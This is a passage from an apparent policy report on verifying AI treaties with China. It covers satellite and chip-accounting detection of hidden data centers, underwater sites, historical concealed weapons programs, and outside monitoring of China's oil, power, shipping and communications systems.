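The perfect score above 10 MW also calls for caution, because Clymer could only test the program on data centers that somebody had already found. A building designed to escape notice might look quite different. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from a single open analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in published research.

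Some proposed agreements would have to cover far smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit any cluster of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. That limit is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites reliably find, so the proposal would also rely on chip tracking, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* has the less demanding aim of overseeing work that uses thousands of chips for months, but it still uses satellite images only to supplement stronger methods.

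### One site among a million buildings

A classifier that is nearly always right about individual buildings can still do badly in a search. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency screens a province with a million buildings, exactly one of which is a hidden AI data center. Its software recognises a data center 95% of the time and wrongly flags only one ordinary building in a thousand:

False alarms = 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

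Chance that a flagged building is the hidden site = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

The agency has narrowed a million buildings to about a thousand, but almost all of these are false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 3%, the share of American commercial buildings with central chillers, the list would have 30,000 buildings.

A second source of information can shorten the list. Suppose the agency also has electricity records that rule out 99% of the ordinary buildings and correctly flag the hidden site 90% of the time. About ten false alarms remain, few enough for analysts to study each in detail. However, the chance that the real site is still on the list falls from 95% to about 86%, because each filter can also wrongly remove it.

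This calculation assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. But a refrigerated warehouse might be a false positive for both, since it has large chillers and uses power all night. Koopmanschap and Barten favour the same general approach, using satellites as a first filter and other methods to check the results.

The example also leaves out ordinary data centers, which the software would correctly flag. An agency searching all of China would have to work out which of more than 1,000 data centers held undisclosed AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers the related problem of undeclared chips inside a data center that a government has already declared. A search for unknown buildings would not find those chips.

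A developer who spread its chips across many tiny sites would make each one harder to see but give searchers more chances to find one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) works through a case in which someone secretly carries out 10²⁶ calculations over two years with 16 chips at each site. That takes about 130 sites. If they are among 235,000 places that could host such a cluster, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The arithmetic for about 5,400 inspections over the two years is:

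1 − (1 − 130 ÷ 235,000)⁵⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

No foreign government can inspect thousands of Chinese buildings at random, so this result matters mainly for a future agreement. The 10 MW threshold also has a weakness in this case, because the 2,080 chips spread across the 130 sites would draw less than 3 MW even in a single building. A developer willing to wait two years could therefore train a model on the scale of today's best without ever building a site that satellites reliably find, though competitors would probably have moved far ahead by then.

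### Chips without a known owner

Outsiders can also estimate how many chips could be hidden by subtracting those whose owners they know from all the chips ever made. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Another 1.12 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to other owners. The figures must be in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than physical chips, because China had bought about 1.5 million H20s alone.

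Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They based the reduction from 4.5 million to one million on judgement rather than calculation. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of its "Other" category, but it can confidently estimate the holdings of some smaller owners in it, such as Tesla.

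The limit is too loose to be useful for a single site. A million H100s would draw about 1,300 MW, slightly more than the IT power of Colossus 2, and nobody could plausibly hide a data center that size. The limit is more useful for bounding the total that a government might spread across many hidden sites.

It doesn't hold for China even in that sense, because Epoch AI attributed the 1.12 million to the country as a whole. By the standard it applied to the 15.7 million, none of them has a known owner. ChinaTalk's count of H100e inside China is higher, at 1.82 million, because it includes smuggled chips. The four Chinese sites in Epoch AI's public directory have about 274,000 H100e, so over 1.5 million of ChinaTalk's total have no location in that directory. China probably had around 2.5 million H100e by the end of September 2026, and subtracting the same 274,000 would leave more than 2.2 million.

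Most of those chips are surely at ordinary commercial and government sites, like the ones Strider counted. But the subtraction can't show which chips, if any, are at unreported sites.

Smuggling weakens the limit further. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100e in indictments and press reports alone, and its estimate of the total ranges up to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips alone would exceed Koopmanschap and Barten's million. Some smuggled chips may also be among the 15.7 million, if analysts still attribute them to their original buyer.

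Chinese production is the other difficulty, because Huawei's output is much less certain than Nvidia's, although its shortages make a large secret stockpile unlikely.

A count with this much error can't detect a moderate diversion. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be about 4% of China's total, while credible estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million. Chip accounting couldn't reveal a hidden program the size of Horinger, though it might rule out one larger than all of China's known computing.

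The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a secret Chinese project begun a year before an international agreement could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, quoted in comments under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, is an 80% interval and assumes that American officials carry out the group's recommended policies well. The range equals about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million H100e above.

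The project's central figure is much higher, 1.5 million H100e, because its scenario is set in a future with far more chips. The project calls the model a best guess and says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects. Its range still suggests that a government might hide an amount of compute that is small by world standards but large enough to train an advanced model.

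### Underwater data centers

A data center on the seabed would be hidden from cameras and radar satellites. China has more experience with underwater data centers than any other country. The Chinese company Highlander is the only company that runs them commercially, and its sites are off the island of Hainan. A newer facility near Shanghai, which started up in May 2026, is only partly submerged and was running at 2.3 MW.

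*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state could secretly carry out a training run underwater with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, though at great cost. It also finds that outsiders could notice the construction much more easily than the finished site.

Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW of power and perhaps 75 to 100 steel capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing undersea cables can carry that much, and seawater makes cooling easy. But nobody has built anything close to it. Microsoft's largest test capsule, which spent two years on the seabed off Scotland, drew 240 kW and contained no AI chips.

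Repairs are the biggest obstacle to running a large cluster in sealed capsules. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. Many common faults require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even then.

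Once running, the site would be hard to detect with foreign sensors. In most coastal waters, the waste heat would disperse before it noticeably warmed the surface. The electrical equipment would hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz, which a sensor might pick up from 5 to 20 km away. A sensor that close would usually be inside China's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound, so the sensor's owner would need other evidence to identify a data center.

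Construction requires shipyards that can build large pressure vessels and ships that can lay heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues estimate that the world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the necessary cables. Satellites can monitor the yards and track the ships by radar and by their AIS position signals. The ships would also have to return for maintenance.

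This is less reassuring in China's case than in most countries'. China has its own submarine yards, and in 2021 foreigners lost much of their ship-tracking (AIS) data from Chinese coastal waters for a time. Cable work for a secret site could also be mistaken for work on an offshore wind farm, or finish before anyone started watching. Even so, Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than one underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Sites of those two kinds might be easier to detect once running, but they would be much easier to repair, and their construction would attract less attention.

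### Iraq, Iran and China's missile silos

Governments have tried to hide other large projects, and outsiders have taken anywhere from a few months to nine years to find them.

| Project | Work began | Public discovery | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | A defector, and inspectors after a war |
| Iran's plant at Natanz | About 2001 | August 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
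| Iran's plant at Fordow | 2006 or 2007, possibly earlier | September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |
| China's missile silo fields | 2020 and 2021 | June to August 2021 | Commercial satellite images |

Iraq began its secret program after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. To enrich uranium, or increase the share of the type that can fuel a bomb, it relied mainly on calutrons, machines with enormous electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War but later turned to other methods, so few analysts were looking for them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s without uncovering the program.

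American aircraft bombed the main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, during the 1991 Gulf War, before the US government understood what it was. After Iraq's defeat, the United Nations imposed much more intrusive inspections. A defector described the calutrons, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. For nine years, the main problem had been working out what the plant was for, since anyone with a satellite could see the buildings.

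Natanz stayed secret for a much shorter time. Iran began to build the plant around 2001, and in August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, revealed it at a press conference. Analysts then concluded from commercial satellite images that it was probably an enrichment plant, and the IAEA visited in February 2003, before Iran had finished the main underground halls.

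Fordow was smaller and inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Iran said that work had started in 2007, but the IAEA found signs of construction in satellite images from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. American officials said they had known about the site for years, so the public can learn of a hidden facility long after governments do.

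The discovery of China's missile silo fields is the most encouraging case for analysts without access to classified information. In June 2021, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute reported about 120 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, in July, and researchers at the US Air Force's Air University identified a third in August. Construction at Yumen had begun in 2020, and construction at Hami only a few months before that field was found.

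The silos were unusually easy to recognise. Builders spaced them about 3 km apart in a regular grid and covered many with large domes, which analysts had already seen at a Chinese missile training area. Hardly any civilian project looks like that, so a search would produce few false alarms. It is also unclear how hard China tried to hide the silos. A data center, by contrast, may stand in an industrial park among dozens of similar roofs, and even a clear image may not show that it is for AI.

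In some respects, a large data center should be easier to find than a uranium enrichment plant. Modern enrichment plants use centrifuges, which need little electricity, and a small plant can fit inside a mountain with few outward signs. A 100 MW data center needs a large power supply and has to release the heat it produces. But uranium leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can collect from a building long after the equipment has gone. AI chips leave no comparable trace, so inspectors who arrived after the chips were removed might find only an empty hall.

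Iraq and Iran had agreed to restrictions on their nuclear programs, so an undeclared enrichment plant was evidence of a violation. China has made no such promise about data centers, so it has had little reason to put much effort into hiding them from treaty monitors. Analysts find Chinese data centers easily today, but that may not hold if a treaty gave China a reason to hide them. The historical record probably also overstates how easy it is to detect secret projects, because it includes only those that somebody eventually found.

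The greatest difference between a hidden data center and a hidden enrichment plant is how soon each can finish its work. Iran's opponents took a year or more to discover Natanz and Fordow, but still did so before either plant was producing enriched uranium in quantity, which left years to respond. Chinese builders can finish a 100 MW data center in less than 12 months, and 100,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ calculations in about two weeks. With the same delay in detection, a hidden data center could finish its work before outsiders found it.

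## How well can China's power, fuel, transport and communications systems be watched?

Most of the systems that keep China's economy and armed forces running are too big to hide. Outsiders can find the oil tanks, power stations, ports and cable landing points, and can often tell how full or busy they are. They know much less about how these systems depend on one another, how much spare capacity there is and how long repairs would take.

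### Measuring the oil in a tank

Many crude oil tanks have a floating roof, a deck that rests on the oil and moves up and down with it. When the roof is low, the rim of the tank casts a crescent-shaped shadow on it. If the camera is directly overhead, the length of that shadow gives the depth of the roof:

depth of roof below rim = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

Suppose a hypothetical tank is 20 metres high and 80 metres across, and the sun is 40° above the horizon. If the rim casts a 10-metre shadow on the roof, the roof is 8.4 metres below the rim. That leaves 11.6 metres of oil, or about 367,000 barrels, so the tank is 58% full.

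An analyst who doesn't know the sun's angle can use the shadow that the tank casts on the ground outside, because both shadows lengthen and shorten together:

share full = 1 − (length of shadow on roof ÷ length of shadow on ground)

In this example the outside shadow is 23.8 metres long, which again gives 58%.

Kaleem, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Points, Not Pixels*, trained and tested software on nearly 25,000 computer-generated tank images for which they knew the true oil level. When the software corrected for the camera's angle, its volume estimates were off by an average of 1.3% of the tank's capacity. With the camera 25 to 30° from vertical, the formula misjudged the roof's height by 14% of the tank's height without the correction and 1.3% with it. A high sun also makes the estimates less accurate because it shortens the shadow. With the sun above 70°, nearly half of the estimates missed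 by more than 2% of the tank's height.

Real images are harder to use. In a set of American aerial photographs with 60-centimetre pixels, the median tank was 56 pixels across, and a shadow might be a few pixels wide. In the example above, misplacing the shadow's edge by one such pixel would change the estimate by about 16,000 barrels. Kaleem and colleagues ran their software on 6,558 real tanks, and about half of the estimates passed checks for internal consistency. They had no gauge readings to compare with, so nobody knows how accurate the estimates were. Over thousands of Chinese tanks, random errors should largely cancel out, but a mistake that affects every tank, such as a wrong assumption about wall heights, would remain.

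Radar satellites can also measure the roof's height. A pulse that bounces off both the roof and the wall returns a strong echo, and the satellite measures how far away it came from. If the beam arrives at 35° from vertical and the roof sinks 5 metres, the echo comes from about 4 metres farther away.

### Oil stored underground

Neither method works for a rock cavern, because nothing at the surface moves as the oil level changes. An analyst may find the pumps and the tunnel entrance, and perhaps estimate the cavern's size from the rock dug out of it, but can't tell whether the cavern is full or empty.

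Hickin (2026), in *Inside China's crude oil stockpiling black box*, put China's total crude stocks at around 1.3 billion barrels in February 2026, but noted that such estimates probably exclude underground caverns that can hold another 100 to 150 million barrels. The underground share is growing. According to S&P Global, industry sources expected eight sites with 271 million barrels of new commercial storage to open in 2026, much of it underground. That would bring China's total crude storage capacity to more than 2.39 billion barrels.

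The Chinese government used to disclose more about its oil reserves. According to Kpler's *Bucking the trend*, the last public update on their locations came out in 2017, and in 2019 officials gave only a total, equal to about 80 days of demand. *China's strategic petroleum reserve as a geoeconomic tool*, a RAND Europe study by Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Patel (2026), uses public sources to map at least 22 sites above and below ground as of 2023, up from four in 2009.

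For oil they can't see, analysts rely on subtraction:

change in stocks = imports + domestic production − oil processed by refineries

Russell (2026), in *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*, worked this out for August 2026 from official data, in millions of barrels per day:

8.93 + 4.34 − 13.91 = −0.64

China therefore seems to have taken about 20 million barrels out of storage that month. The calculation covers caverns as well as tanks, but it gives only the change in stocks, not their level. Small errors in the official figures also add up, so a 3% error in the refinery figure would shift the estimate of stocks by about 150 million barrels in a year. Kpler's own accounts had a similar gap, with about 140 million barrels missing between September 2025 and February 2026. That is more than the 100 million barrels Kpler estimates the government's underground reserves hold.

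### Estimates of China's reserves

The US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes some of the highest estimates of China's oil stocks. Its *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026) gives nearly 1.4 billion barrels for December 2025, of which the Chinese government held about 360 million and companies the rest. EIA's *Global Energy Security Data* (2026) shows the total reaching 1.54 billion barrels in the first quarter of 2026 and then falling slightly. Energy Connects' *China Close to Tapping Commercial Oil Stockpiles, FGE Says* (2026) reports a lower figure from Kayrros, a company that analyses satellite images of tanks.

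| Estimate | Date | Million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| EIA | December 2025 | Nearly 1,400 |
| Hickin | February 2026 | About 1,300, probably without caverns |
| Kayrros, in Energy Connects | March 2026 | 1,264 (851 commercial, 413 strategic) |
| Kpler | End of April 2026 | 1,232 |
| Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues | May 2026 | 1,100 to 1,400 |
| EIA | Second quarter of 2026 | 1,492 |
| Energy Aspects, in Russell | September 9, 2026 | 1,230, in onshore tanks |

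The EIA's figure for the second quarter is 260 million barrels above Kpler's for April, a difference equal to about 26 days of China's net imports. The estimates are also not fully independent, because the EIA uses data from Kayrros and Kpler, among others, and Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues cite the EIA. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) calls the agency's estimate of how fast China was adding to its stocks "highly uncertain". Still, even the lowest figure in the table is more than twice the 413 million barrels that the American government held in reserve at the end of 2025.

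Analysts also disagree about how much of the oil belongs to the Chinese government. This matters less than it would elsewhere because an energy law that took effect in 2025 lets the government order companies to release their stocks in an emergency.

### The oil shock of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the war that followed all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Middle East's oil. China's seaborne oil imports fell from 11.7 million barrels a day in February to 8.4 million in April, according to Kpler. Kpler's estimate of China's oil stocks rose by 8 million barrels in April, although the drop in imports should have reduced them sharply. Axios' *The China surprise* (2026) describes commodity analysts as confounded.

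Kpler had four possible explanations. It might have underestimated China's stocks before the war, refineries might be using less oil than it thought, or Chinese oilfields might be producing more. The fourth was that oil had moved from caverns into tanks. Satellites would record the oil arriving in the tanks but not leaving the caverns, so the country's reserves could shrink while the visible tanks filled up. Kpler couldn't determine how much each explanation contributed.

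Official data later explained much of the fall in China's oil imports. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How China Is Managing Lower Oil Imports* found that net imports in the second quarter of 2026 were 3.5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. China had been adding 1.57 million barrels a day to storage in 2025, but that quarter it withdrew 0.36 million a day instead. That switch accounts for 54% of the fall in imports, and nearly all the rest came from refineries processing 1.6 million barrels a day less.

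China therefore got through the quarter mainly by buying less oil for storage and refining less, and drew only lightly on its reserves. It could refine less partly because it restricted fuel exports and partly because demand fell. Energy Connects' *China Taps Commercial Oil Stockpiles to Help Weather Gulf Shock* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, cites an analyst at the data company Vortexa who said the spread of electric vehicles had contributed to a drop of about 1 million barrels a day in fuel demand. Some plants made chemicals from coal instead of oil. Analysts could not have learned how little oil China would need from measuring its reserves in February, even if they had measured every tank and cavern perfectly.

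Once China started to use its stocks, the two methods agreed fairly well. Satellite data from Kayrros showed a fall of almost 25 million barrels in the month to June 7. Russell's monthly figures, calculated from official data, imply a fall of about 19 million over the same period.

Changes over a few days are harder to interpret. Russell cites tank data showing a fall of 24 million barrels in about the first nine days of September, and takes it as a sign that China was drawing on its stocks faster. The fall works out to about 2.7 million barrels a day, nearly three times the rate in June, so some of it may have been measurement error or oil being moved into caverns.

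### Power plants and night lights

A coal-fired power plant is easy to recognise from its chimney, coal yard and cooling towers. A thermal image may show whether the boilers and cooling water are warm, and if they are, the plant is probably running. Analysts can use the plume of water vapour above the plant to estimate how much electricity it produces.

*Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) explains how Climate TRACE, a group that tracks greenhouse gas emissions, uses satellite images to estimate how much electricity power plants generate. The group trained software to relate a plant's visible plume to its output, using images of plants in the United States, Europe and Australia, where operators report generation at least hourly. The software can then estimate the output of a plant that publishes no data. It is hard to check how accurate these estimates are for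 Chinese plants without Chinese data.

The method works only for plants with certain kinds of cooling tower, or with chimneys where water washes sulphur out of the smoke. For the others, Climate TRACE multiplies the plant's capacity by an average for its country and fuel. If that average were 50%, the estimate for a 1,000 MW plant would be:

1,000 × 0.5 = 500 MW

The answer would be the same whether the plant ran at full power all year or was shut. That is good enough for adding up a country's emissions, but not for working out how much the plant ran.

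Satellites can also measure the gases a power plant emits. *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (Deb and Das, 2025) combines readings of carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide to estimate emissions, using satellite observations of more than 71 plants. A plant that burns more coal emits more carbon dioxide and usually generates more power, so emissions are a rough guide to output. Scarce data and complicated weather limit the accuracy, and the method doesn't work for nuclear, hydroelectric, wind or solar plants.

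Night lights give a broader picture of economic activity. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' official economic growth with satellite measurements of growth in their night-time light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies, even after Martinez allowed for other differences between the countries. Martinez concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a reported 5% would really be about 3.7%. But this is an average for autocracies, and China may exaggerate more or less.

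*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) includes a test of China's local GDP figures. It estimates how national GDP relates to night light, then uses the light from each prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, to predict that prefecture's GDP. Between 2011 and 2019, the official local figures averaged about 2.3 percentage points higher than the predictions. Because the test takes the national figure as its benchmark, it can't show whether Beijing exaggerates too. The best version of the model was off by about 4% on average, so a small discrepancy in one prefecture is weak evidence of exaggeration.

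Satellite images of lights at night are a poor guide to where electricity is used, because they show street lamps but not the far greater power used indoors by an aluminium smelter or a data center. The images are better at showing blackouts. Only after a grid has failed can analysts learn something about how fast it recovers, by measuring how quickly the lights come back on.

The grid is visible because high-voltage lines and most large substations stand in the open. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. New images will show the lines they build, but not how heavily each line is loaded or which customers the grid operator would cut off first in a shortage.

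### Ports and ships without signals

Ships' own position signals are the easiest way to follow trade, but foreigners lost access to some of this data from Chinese waters in 2021, and crews can switch off their transmitters or send false positions. Crews carrying sanctioned oil have a strong reason to do so. Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues cite an estimate that 22% of the crude China imported in 2025 was under sanctions, with many Iranian and Venezuelan barrels probably passing through Malaysia. Crews also hide their positions for security, and the EIA warns that signals from the Strait of Hormuz have been especially unreliable since the war began. The EIA fills the gaps by checking where cargoes started and ended up, and it often revises the results.

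Radar images can reveal ships that send no signal, because a steel hull reflects radar much more strongly than water does. An analyst marks every bright shape in the image, removes those that match a ship's reported position at that moment, and investigates the rest. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part I* (2020) gives an example of radar images showing ships without signals that appeared to be transferring cargo to each other at sea. In an image with 5-metre pixels, a 330-metre supertanker is about 66 pixels long, so its size is easy to estimate. A sharper photograph may show enough of the deck to identify the ship.

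Images of the port can then help show whether a tanker has unloaded, because it rides higher in the water afterward. A supertanker carries around 2 million barrels, enough to fill three tanks like the one in the earlier example, so an analyst can estimate how much it delivered by comparing the tank roofs before and after its visit. This gives only an approximate figure if a refinery is drawing oil from the same tanks.

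Together these images can replace much of the missing information about a ship's position, size and probable load. They don't show who owns the cargo, where it came from, or what the ship does between satellite passes. An analyst can also count a port's berths, cranes and stacks of containers, but how much more the port could handle if a neighbouring one closed depends on its crews, its software and the spare capacity on its railway line.

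### Cables and exchanges

Outsiders can map much of a country's communications network from public information. Nautical charts mark many undersea cables so that ships don't drop anchor on them. The stations where cables come ashore and the exchanges where networks connect are buildings with addresses.

An analyst can also map the internet from a distance with the traceroute tool. It sends a series of messages, each with a limit on how many routers (the machines that direct traffic) may pass it on. The first message expires at the first router, which normally sends back an error notice. The second expires at the next router, and so on, until the analyst has a list of the routers on the path and the delay to each. As with the location checks for chips, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. Networks also announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and public archives of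 these announcements show which networks are connected.

A map of the routes that messages take today can easily miss a backup route, which may carry nothing until the main one fails. Two routes that look separate on the map may run through the same trench, where a single digging accident could cut both. The map also doesn't show how much traffic each link carries, and it leaves out any military network with no public connection.

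Control systems are the computers that open valves, switch power lines and set railway signals. They are even harder to study from outside because careful operators keep them off the public internet. Satellite images can't show whether a pumping station's operator can run it by hand or needs a working data link to another city.

### Dependencies, spare capacity and repair times

| System | What outsiders can usually observe | What decides how it copes in a crisis |
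|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Tanks, and the oil under floating roofs | Oil in caverns, and how far users can cut back |
| Electricity | Plants, lines and substations, and the output of some plants | Spare transformers, and which customers lose power first |
| Ports and shipping | Ships, berths, cranes and stockpiles | Crews, rail connections, and room to take diverted ships |
| Communications | Cables, exchanges and the routes in use | Backup routes, control systems and repair crews |

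Most of the items in the last column are indoors or underground, or exist only in plans. Some, such as an order to ration diesel, have no physical form until a crisis begins.

These systems also depend on each other. A railway brings coal to a power plant, the plant powers the railway's signals, and both need a communications network that runs on electricity. Someone with a complete set of images might know where every part is and still not know which failure would stop the others. That depends heavily on backup generators and how much fuel is stored beside them.

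Repair times are just as hard to judge from above. A new large transformer can take more than a year to arrive from the factory, but installing one that is already in a warehouse may take only weeks. Two substations that look identical could therefore be out of service for very different lengths of time. Published tenders show which spare parts a company wanted to buy, which might give an analyst some idea of its stock, but they don't show what it has left.

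### What intruders can learn from inside a network

The best public evidence of how a government might find out such things comes from intrusions into American networks. American officials and companies use the name Volt Typhoon for a hacking group that Washington says works for the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies and their foreign partners reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The hackers had looked for diagrams and documents about control systems and electrical switching equipment.

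A satellite could have photographed the same substations, but the images would not have shown how their operators control them. Lin (2026), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that a group like Volt Typhoon stays in a network long enough to learn its "architecture, dependencies, users, administrative rhythms" and "restoration pathways" (how the operator would get it working again). Satellite images leave out nearly all of this information.

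Lin thinks that if China knew how American forces depend on particular ports, railway junctions and fuel systems, it could look for the few places where a small disruption would delay them most. Lin expects the aim in a crisis to be "selective paralysis" rather than general destruction. This is an informed interpretation by Lin, who runs a technology company called Twenty Technologies and infers the group's purpose from the kind of access it kept. Lin also quotes an assessment by American intelligence agencies that Chinese cyberattacks during a war over Taiwan would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport.

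China denies responsibility. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said that Volt Typhoon looked more like a criminal ransomware group, and accused American agencies of inventing a Chinese threat to get more money from Congress. Outsiders can't fully check either account, because much of the evidence about who was behind the intrusions is secret. But what someone could learn with that kind of access doesn't depend on who the intruders were.

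An American agency inside the network of a Chinese grid company or port could presumably learn the same kinds of things. Whether any agency has such access is also secret. An agency that did would learn only about the companies whose networks it had entered, and what it learned could go out of date when those companies replaced their equipment.

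## What happens when a government misjudges an adversary's capacity?

A bad estimate does harm when someone acts on it. A government that overestimates a rival may build weapons it doesn't need or start a war to remove a danger that isn't there. If it underestimates the rival, it may discover the danger too late to respond. The United States has made both mistakes, and its memory of one has sometimes contributed to the other.

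### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts knew that the Soviets could build missiles able to reach the United States, but they had little evidence of how many. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could produce if the government gave them priority. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

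| American intelligence estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 missiles in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Historians now put the actual number in 1961 at about four to six launchers, so the February 1960 forecast was too high by a factor of at least 20. The estimates fell mainly because of Corona, the first American photographic satellite. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and later flights found very few launch sites.

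The United States and its allies made several consequential decisions before the estimate of Soviet missile strength was corrected. In November 1957 a committee that advised President Eisenhower recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than a year's defence budget. Eisenhower rejected most of it. But in December NATO agreed to station American medium-range missiles in Europe, and 60 went to Britain, 30 to Italy and 15 to Turkey. Khrushchev resented the missiles in Turkey, and President Kennedy secretly promised to remove them as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Efforts to check the estimate also did harm. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane that was looking for missile sites, and the incident wrecked a summit in Paris.

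Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. In March 1961 he asked Congress for ten more missile submarines, for a total of 29, and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new American ICBM. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no gap, so the false estimate can't have been the only reason for the build-up. Still, the administration didn't reverse it when the September estimate came out, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

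The next error was an underestimate. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a strategic force as large as America's. By about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

Estimating Huawei's output from what SMIC's factories could make risks repeating the mistake of 1958, when US analysts estimated the future Soviet missile force from what Soviet factories could build. Huawei's output also depends on other factors, such as the supply of memory, just as the size of the Soviet force depended on whether Khrushchev wanted to pay for hundreds of a clumsy first-generation missile.

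### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear program. In their National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, they acknowledged having "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile but still put it at 100 to 500 metric tons. They also said they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's efforts because of its "denial and deception".

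After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led search team, found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program in 1991.

The analysts had good reason to suspect concealment, since Iraq had hidden its calutrons from them and from inspectors throughout the 1980s. They were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. But once they assumed that Iraq was skilled at hiding weapons, they could explain away every failure to find any.

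Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a fruitless search should count. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a country has a stockpile, and that a search would miss it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 67%

If the analyst thinks the country hides things perfectly, an empty search is uninformative and the chance stays at 80%. It can't rise, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing when there is nothing to find as when something is hidden. An analyst who becomes more suspicious after each empty search is reasoning incorrectly, even if the suspicion turns out to be right.

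US analysts saw what looked like more suspicious trucks in satellite images of Iraqi ammunition depots and took this as a sign of a growing chemical weapons program. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that part of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures. Counts of Chinese data centers could also rise just because more people are looking for them.

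The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The estimate helped persuade Congress and the public to support it, though the Bush administration had other motives and had begun planning for war before the agencies wrote the estimate. If the agencies had been more honest about how little they knew, the case for war would have been harder to make.

### DeepSeek's chips

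DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and V3's successor, R1, on January 20, 2025. R1 was roughly as good at reasoning as o1, which OpenAI had unveiled four months earlier. DeepSeek charged developers about 4% as much for R1 as OpenAI charged for o1, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which wiped out nearly $600 billion of its market value.

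American export controls rested partly on the assumption, described by Rhodium Group, that a developer needs huge numbers of the latest chips to compete with the best. DeepSeek's R1 model seemed to show that this was wrong. People who had believed it could conclude either that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted or that it needed far fewer than they had thought.

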